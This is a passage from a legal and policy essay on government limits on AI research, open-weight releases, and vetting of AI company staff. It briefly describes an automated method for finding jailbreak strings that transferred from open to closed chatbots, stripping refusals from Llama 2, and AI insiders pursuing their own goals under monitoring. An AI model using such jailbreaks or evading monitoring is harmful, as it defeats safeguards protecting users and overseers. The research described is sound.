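| Details of the bird-flu experiments, 2011 | Journals, on official advice | About six months | The advisers changed their minds |

The table understates how well secrecy works, because it can't include secrets that nobody has found out. Still, it suggests that secrecy usually delays the spread of knowledge, by amounts that vary a lot. The delay is likely to be shorter in AI, where many well-funded teams work on the same problems. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, but revealed little about how it had trained it. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced a comparable model.

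As with a delayed release, a few months of secrecy may be enough if defenders use the time, but four months wouldn't be long enough to work out how to control superintelligence. Anyone who proposes secrecy should therefore be able to say what will happen before the secret gets out.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping research secret can hide mistakes as well as dangers, because outside researchers often find faults that a developer has missed. In 2023 a group that included researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an automated method for finding strings of text that made several companies' chatbots give answers they had been trained to refuse. The group told the companies before publishing, and its paper led others to study the weakness and look for defences. If AI safety research were open only to people with security clearances, most outside researchers could not do it, including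 nearly all foreign ones.

The public also needs research to decide what to do about AI. In 1953 newspapers announced that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. American scientists knew that it was a less advanced device, but secrecy kept them from saying so. A government that classified AI research could leave voters unable to tell whether warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated or official reassurances were false. This should be a serious objection for people who fear AI, because the evidence they need to persuade everyone else would be among the first to be classified.

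Human rights law protects an interest in science as well as freedom of speech. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this as including a right to take part in science. States may limit these rights by law for the general welfare, so the article wouldn't protect instructions for causing a pandemic, but it would count against a rule that excluded foreign or independent researchers from a whole field. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States has only signed it.

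A secrecy order can also severely harm one person. A doctoral student whose thesis the state classifies may lose her degree and several years of work, so she has a strong claim to compensation and to review by a judge with the necessary security clearance.

### The NSA and AI codebreaking

In December 2026 it emerged that the US government had been restricting research at AI companies without going to court. The research concerned weaknesses that the companies' models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure, rather than how to build AI. Breaking cryptography would be extremely damaging, but wouldn't in itself be a catastrophe on the scale of mass death. The case is therefore better evidence of how the government restrains research than of how dangerous AI research is.

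*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether they all did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that sources told Reuters all three had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

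In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) didn't mention a pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", and were not publishing their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It would be odd for the companies to endorse this view if they had stopped their own research, unless they had stopped reluctantly.

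*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should hold back a finding that threatens systems in use while people assess it and fix them. But it opposes slowing discovery itself, because a cipher earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and no one can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so this isn't a disinterested view, but the history of cryptography supports it. Both cryptographic secrets in the table ended because academics made the same discoveries independently.

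One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, most of the American lead in this area could be gone. A defender of the pause could answer that the time was used well. The government warned the public on December 2 and told organisations to move to newer encryption, without revealing how to attack the old kind. This is roughly what Goldwasser means by careful disclosure, though it doesn't explain why research had to stop as well.

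Geo News reports that the NSA is considering further restrictions: security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the US government will classify their work and forbid them to look at it. Morland's editors refused clearances for much the same reason.

Giving the NSA the right to see findings first would also create a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years so it could use the flaw for spying. Hackers then obtained and released the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 an attack based on that tool disrupted hospitals across Britain.

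If the government had asked a court to stop the companies from publishing, it would have had to show immediate harm. That might have been difficult, since both the companies and the authorities said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The government could have replied that this was true only as long as the methods stayed secret, and a judge might well have agreed. But no judge has considered the question, and no one has had to show that pausing research was necessary when the companies could have kept their results secret instead.

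Informal requests of this kind have a long history. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. No court decided whether the commission could have forced the magazine to do so.

The First Amendment restricts some informal government pressure on speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of "objectionable" titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to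 persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

Finding someone to bring the case is difficult. In *Bantam Books*, the distributor gave in and the publishers sued. AI companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which buys their products and controls chip exports. They may also agree with it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government should decide who sees codebreaking research and when. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the results would struggle to prove that the company withheld them because of official pressure rather than its own judgment. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lost because they couldn't prove this kind of connection.

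VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of the government's handling of encryption, which may have been sensible. But no agency has the legal power to license AI models, and even a wise request lacks the clear, public basis that human rights law requires if companies feel unable to refuse it.

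The government could fix much of this without revealing any dangerous mathematics. It could disclose that it made each request and under what authority, let a judge review the reasons in private, and set an end date. In the present case, a natural end date would be the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption.

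## Restrictions on releasing open models

A scientific paper can explain how to do something, but an AI model can often do it for the user. Publishing a model's weights can therefore be both more useful and more dangerous than publishing a paper. Blocking the release of weights is also less clearly a restriction on speech than blocking a paper.

### What release allows

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately on her own machine. She can study how it works, retrain it for a new purpose and give copies to as many people as she likes. She can also make it stop refusing harmful requests, as researchers did with Llama 2 for $200.

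A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add a filter, close accounts or switch the model off. If it has published the weights, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

Most open models aren't fully open source, so users can modify them but can't rebuild them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the full sense of the term for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition requires.

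Open models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla estimated the typical gap at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. These figures measure how long open models take to match the test scores of closed ones, not how much harm open models do.

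### Encryption, DVDs and skeleton keys

The main court rulings on whether code is speech are narrower than opponents of restrictions often suggest when they cite them to argue that model weights are speech.

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and he sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges held that his source code, the text a programmer writes, was expressive, because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to one another much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code also controls a computer, but the majority held that this function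 doesn't remove the protection the code would otherwise have as expression.

The majority stressed that much software isn't expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it.

Less than five months after the ruling, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case. Their order of September 30, also called *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without another appeals court ruling. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding on any court, though it is one of the best-known opinions supporting the idea that code is speech.

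In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the code's function matters when a court decides whether the government may restrict it. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but said he would need a licence for an electronic version. The court said the government must show that the harms it seeks to prevent are "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back for reconsideration under new export rules, so it never decided whether the licence requirement was lawful.

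In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued after a hacker magazine posted DeCSS online, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit (2001) took a broad view of speech, reasoning that experienced programmers can read even object code and that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. But the judges upheld an order against posting DeCSS because the order targeted what the program did, not what it told people. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which could apply even to keys with slogans on them. They also gave weight to how quickly one person could send the program around the world.

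### Whether weights express anything

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. People write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, and they teach and discuss them. Nobody writes the weights or discusses their trillions of numbers one by one. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected, though they say it refused protection, and the Second Circuit later accepted that object code can be speech. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, because a programmer can read object code far more easily than anyone can read an idea in a model's weights.

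Researchers learn a great deal from weights. An automated method for tricking chatbots, published in 2023, depended on open models. The researchers used the weights to work out which strings of text to try, and the same strings then worked on closed models. But biologists also learn a great deal from viruses, which aren't messages, so the fact that researchers learn from weights doesn't make the weights a message. A better argument is that researchers need access to weights to do their work and publish the results. A developer could meet some of that need by letting them examine the weights on a secure computer, although this would favour people with a university to vouch for them.

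Some weights have a stronger claim to be expressive. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson point out in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that small groups sometimes shape a model carefully to reflect their own views. A model that a church trained to explain its teachings would be much more like a pamphlet than a general-purpose chatbot is.

### Whose speech a model produces

Even if weights aren't speech, a ban on releasing them limits what people can read. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that this matters less than it seems, because no one with First Amendment rights is speaking. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer can't predict most of what it will produce and would disagree with much of it, so the output is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. The user isn't speaking either, because asking a question doesn't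 make someone the author of the answer.

Salib accepts that people have an interest in listening, but thinks courts protect it only weakly when the speaker has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without applying strict scrutiny. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. On Salib's view, the government may restrict a model's output for a genuine and legitimate reason.

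Volokh and colleagues give listeners much more protection. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The foreign governments that sent the propaganda had no clear right to speak, so the Court relied on the recipients' rights. Similarly, Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights. Volokh and colleagues also compare AI to a camera. Courts protect people who film the police because the film helps those people speak later.

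Salib replies that *Lamont* was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That was part of the problem, but his test for output still seems too weak. A government that wanted to stop chatbots from discussing abortion could probably find a respectable reason, such as preventing medical misinformation. Volokh and colleagues have the better argument about such restrictions.

Their argument is less useful against a narrow rule on weapons. The government can restrict even fully protected speech to serve a compelling interest, and few interests are more compelling than preventing a pandemic. If a company sells a model's answers online, a right to read those answers also doesn't obviously include a right to own the model. But the company may refuse some lawful questions, and it can keep a record of all of them.

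The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* defends starting with users' rights, but acknowledges that the right to receive speech needs limits, or it could block regulation of every product that produces words.

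### The censor's deadline

If weights or outputs are protected, a law requiring permission to release a model is a prior restraint. It can survive if it has the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that censors must decide within a short, fixed time, that to suppress a film they must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and that the court must rule promptly.

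The export rules in *Bernstein* failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant couldn't appeal to a court. Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme must make the censor go to court. Mark and Scher say that a scheme for AI models would need clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government would have to justify any refusal.

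Suppose an agency had 45 days to test an open model, after which it had to allow the release or ask a judge to block it. The weights would stay private until the judge ruled. This is a reasonable way to handle an irreversible release, because a wrongly delayed model can still come out later. But the deadlines have to be binding. If officials could keep asking for more tests, the model would be out of date before they finished, and the delay would amount to a ban.

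### Rules about abilities and rules about messages

A law that targets a model's capabilities may face an easier test than one that targets the content of its output. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, rather than strict scrutiny, to a content-neutral law, meaning one that doesn't restrict speech because of its content. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not use the least restrictive means, as the Second Circuit noted. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a content-neutral permit scheme doesn't need all of the *Freedman* safeguards, though its standards must be clear enough for a court to review.

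A ban on releasing models that criticise the government would clearly be based on content, whereas a ban on releasing models that can break into a hospital's network unaided would be much closer to a ban on skeleton keys, because it would target what the models can do.

Models that help people make biological weapons are harder to classify. Mark and Scher hope courts will see safety tests as tests of conduct, but they concede that a rule about biological weapons will probably involve filtering text by subject. The Second Circuit's reasoning in *Corley* supports that concern. The court distinguished DeCSS from a recipe, which achieves nothing until a person understands and follows it. A model that hacks computers by itself resembles DeCSS, while one that explains how to grow a virus produces something like a recipe. The government might therefore find it easier to restrict the hacking model,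 even if the biology model could kill more people.

Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to defend a rule on biology. The Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The decision helps to show that preventing a future danger can be a compelling interest. But the ban covered only help coordinated with listed groups, whereas a developer who publishes model weights offers them to everyone.

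### Owning a model

Even if weights aren't speech, people can have good reasons to want open models, such as privacy. Kembery notes that a model small enough to run on someone's own device keeps their data away from cloud companies. The largest open models offer less privacy because most people have to rent the computers that run them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even in compressed form, which would fill at least seven H100 chips. People who rent can choose which company to use, but they don't get complete privacy.

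Another reason is that open models make users less dependent on developers. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava on their phones without a signal, and a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence keeping the recordings with the communities that provided them. A company might never serve these people. Someone who has the weights can keep using the model even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or stops serving her country.

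Open models also make it harder for a few companies or governments to control what AI does for everyone else, which matters a lot to anyone who counts lasting tyranny as a catastrophe. This protection is limited because training a leading model still takes enormous resources, and the companies that publish weights today can stop, leaving users with the old models and no claim to new ones.

### The people who never downloaded it

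A woman who has never used AI can still die in a pandemic that someone started with an open model. She didn't agree to the risk, and nothing she does can remove it. Nozick thought people could forbid someone from playing Russian roulette on others without compensating him. If a developer's own tests show that a model can guide novices through making a virus, she could argue that publishing it is similar.

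The developer can answer that the attacker would be the murderer, and that people may sell kitchen knives even though some buyers will stab someone. That answer is good when the product adds little to what attackers can already do, but much weaker when it makes mass murder possible for people who couldn't otherwise manage it. The woman also has reason to fear that only a few organisations will control powerful AI, a risk she can't refuse either. Her claim is against whichever makes her less safe overall, which might be the release or the ban.

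### How much danger a release adds

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring an open model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. They found too little research to determine this risk for most kinds of misuse.

OpenAI ran one of the most direct tests since then in August 2025, when it released its open gpt-oss models. Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk level, and it was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is good evidence that the release added little risk, although the company was judging its own product. Today's open models are much more capable, so the test is poor evidence about them.

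The existing tools have improved too. In a 2025 test of practical virology, o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. If open models trailed o3 by seven months or less, anyone has been able to download a comparable model for about a year. But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. In the randomised trial that year, access to AI didn't help novices complete the core tasks.

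Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a pandemic virus, and that 1% would succeed with the open models already available. A new model would raise this to 1.5%, but if a government blocks its release, a rival will publish an equally good one three months later. Blocking it prevents half an attack a year for a quarter of a year, or 0.125 attacks. If each attack would kill a million people, blocking the model saves 125,000 lives in expectation, and users lose only three months with it. But if the new model would raise the success rate only to 1.01%, blocking it saves 2,500 lives in expectation. Nobody has measured the real increase for a current model, so neither side can be confident about the result.

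A regulator should compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival, because small increases in risk compound. If each of twenty releases makes attackers 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, every release looks harmless next to its predecessor, but together they raise the success rate by a factor of more than two and a half.

Developers may be able to make open models safer without keeping the weights private. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models then resisted learning the missing material when trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it, and did about as well as before on other subjects. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the method isn't enough by itself. But it restricts users far less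 than a ban does, so a government should find out whether it works on larger models before forbidding their release.

### What governments allow

The United States has no general ban on publishing model weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency reported that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring the risks. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

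The European Union's AI Act spares open models some paperwork, but not if they are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption therefore covers models people can already download, but a developer might still need a licence to publish a new model that used a listed technology. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until China adopts a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

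China's decision may matter more than any American one. All four of the 2026 models in Lambert's timeline of important open releases are Chinese, and a US ban on publishing weights would not stop Americans from downloading them. To prevent that, Congress would have to forbid the downloading itself. The foreign developers would have no First Amendment rights, but their American users could cite *Lamont*.

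## Privacy and speech of workers at AI companies

A company that keeps its weights private has to trust the people who work with them. A model with a trillion parameters, once compressed, fits on a portable drive, and a thief could use it as freely as anyone can use an open model. A stolen training method could be nearly as useful, since it might let a rival build a similar model with few enough chips to escape monitoring. An insider could also sabotage a safety test. Security specialists therefore urge AI companies to run insider-threat programmes, which vet and monitor staff to catch spying, theft or sabotage.

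### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On October 9 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that he was not authorized to attend meetings in the room and that cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

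OpenAI said it had evidence that an employee accused of placing a recording device planned to hide more, but no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that he used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing. It also reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

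Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the main one doesn't contain model weights.

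AI companies are hiring more people to watch for spies. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic has told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

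In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Ding didn't take a leading model's weights, and nobody has accused the OpenAI engineer of doing so. The two cases are good evidence of commercial and state espionage, but weaker evidence that an insider will cause a catastrophe.

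### Locking the door before watching the staff

If one employee in a thousand would steal a model they could access, and 2,000 employees have access, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them would steal it. Limiting access to 50 employees reduces that chance to about 5% without requiring anyone to answer questions about their debts or relatives.

Limiting access is therefore the obvious milder alternative to vetting everyone. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew much the same lesson from the recording case. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had already recommended in 2024 that companies keep copies of the weights on a few secure systems and give fewer people access to them. They also recommended insider-threat programmes, because the 50 people left with access could do a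 great deal of damage.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies ideas from personnel security to AI insiders, meaning AI systems that an organisation trusts with access and that might do harm in pursuit of their own goals. A company can restrict and record an AI agent far more strictly than a person without wronging anyone, but the agent's logs will also contain whatever its human colleagues typed.

### What a clearance involves

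The strictest model for vetting AI workers is the US security clearance. Applicants fill in a form of more than 100 pages, long known as the SF-86, about their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign friends, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the applicant under 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and sexual behaviour.

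The scrutiny continues after she gets the clearance. Under a system called continuous vetting, computers keep checking her criminal, financial and travel records. She must report close relationships with foreigners, get approval for private trips abroad, and tell officials about worrying behaviour by colleagues with clearances.

Only US citizens can normally get a security clearance. In 2022 the research group MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but requiring everyone at AI companies to get a clearance would still force out many of the people who build the models and test them for danger.

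### A labourer, an engineer and a physicist

People refused a security clearance have little recourse. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. It said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that officials should refuse one when in doubt.

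Private contractors have somewhat better protection. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer earning $18,000 a year at a company that made flight simulators, lost his clearance in 1953 because secret informants had described his associations with alleged communists. He ended up working as a draftsman for $4,400 a year. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to take away his livelihood without letting him confront his accusers. In response, President Eisenhower created a hearing process for contractors that still exists.

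The government can also investigate scientists whose work isn't secret. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to background checks that asked about treatment for drug use and invited references to report anything adverse. No justice sided with them. The Court assumed that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal information private, but it found the questions reasonable and noted that a statute limited what the government could do with the answers.

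The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, is a bad precedent for AI safety. In 1954 a review board found him loyal but recommended against restoring his security clearance, partly because he had been unenthusiastic about building the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision, citing a flawed process. A similar board could easily mistake a researcher's doubts about superintelligence for a lack of commitment.

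### Paying for an unapproved book

People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must, for the rest of their lives, submit anything they write on related subjects to the government. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to get approval but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. The Supreme Court still made him hand over all his profits in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), ruling six to three without hearing oral argument.

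The ruling avoids most of the limits that the law places on prior restraint. A court would almost never stop a newspaper from printing Snepp's book, but the government could make Snepp himself ask permission first, because he had agreed to do so and held a position of trust. If the government had AI researchers sign the same kind of agreement, a researcher who left in 2027 might still have to submit an article about AI risk for review in 2050.

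Everyone with an ordinary security clearance makes a lifelong promise not to reveal classified information, but not all of them have to submit manuscripts for review. A government that wanted AI workers to keep secrets could require the promise without the review.

### What AI workers have to do now

No general US law requires employees of AI companies to have security clearances, though those who work on classified government contracts need them, like other contractors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't specify how to vet anyone. In Europe, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists background checks for people who could access unreleased weights.

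The Trump administration has offered AI companies help with vetting staff rather than imposing rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms that taking part is voluntary. A plan to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before wider release is also voluntary, and its terms cover insider risk, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). None of the controls Mascellino describes in September's White House accord involves vetting staff.

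Stricter measures are only proposals. The NSA is considering clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and Barnett and colleagues propose that states keep track of key researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

### A private programme

Companies can do much of the vetting and monitoring of their staff without the government. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and that it has recruited from the intelligence services for roles that watch its own staff. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reviews the job advertisements. Investigators use software that collects company-wide security logs, flags sensitive data leaving the company, and identifies employees who start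 behaving unusually. Anthropic's investigators also conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff.

Huxiu reports that the chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, recommends checking the finances, social lives and social media of people hired for work that affects national security, with polygraph tests where necessary and regular financial checks afterwards.

| | US security clearance | AI company's own programme |
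|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency | The employer |
| What it examines | Relatives, travel, money, drug use, arrests, foreign contacts | Work devices and messages, access logs, background checks, interviews |
| Foreign staff | Almost always excluded | Allowed, and the employer may not discriminate by national origin |
| Polygraph | Routine at some intelligence agencies | Mostly illegal |
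| Publishing | Lifelong duty of secrecy; lifelong review for people with access to the most sensitive intelligence | Whatever the confidentiality agreement says, within limits set by law |
| Appeal | A hearing, but courts rarely review the merits | Whatever the company offers, or a lawsuit |

A private programme is usually less intrusive, but it can be less fair. An agency has to follow published guidelines and explain a refusal as far as secrecy allows, while most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason.

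### What an employer may not do

American law sets few limits on how a company monitors its own computers, particularly if it has told staff about the monitoring. Workers' financial information is slightly better protected. An employer needs a worker's written permission to get a credit report from an outside agency, and California bars employers from using these reports for most jobs. But California's ban has an exception for people with access to trade secrets, which would cover many AI researchers.

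The law is much stricter about polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take one. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, may ask an employee who had access and is reasonably suspected of involvement. OpenAI could perhaps have asked the engineer to take a polygraph after finding the recorder, but it couldn't have tested everyone on the floor as a precaution.

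The ban makes sense because polygraph tests are poor at finding rare offenders. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even with generous assumptions about its accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin. A company may investigate an engineer of any nationality who is in regular contact with a foreign government, but it may not investigate all its Saudi or Chinese engineers because one of them was arrested. That would be unfair for the same reason that removing the praying men from their flight was unfair. The Act has an exception for people who fail to meet a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order, so a government clearance rule could lawfully exclude people whom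 a company could not exclude on its own.

Federal law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship, but not most workers on temporary visas. A company that does more than a security rule requires can break this law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while trying to comply with export controls.

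The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even without a union, but it may not protect warnings about a product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians for disloyalty to a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI workers who complained that their company's model was dangerous could also lose the Act's protection unless they connected the complaint to their own jobs.

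European law gives workers more privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company that banned personal use of its computers had dismissed a sales engineer after reading messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The Romanian courts should have asked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, whether it had good reason to read the messages, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. The European court said an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero. Under this ruling, an AI company could still monitor its engineers closely, but it would have to justify both recording that someone had sent a large file and reading a message.

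### From silence to limited protection

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

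In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about safety, to let workers raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Their main legal argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while much of what worried them was legal.

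Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the danger.

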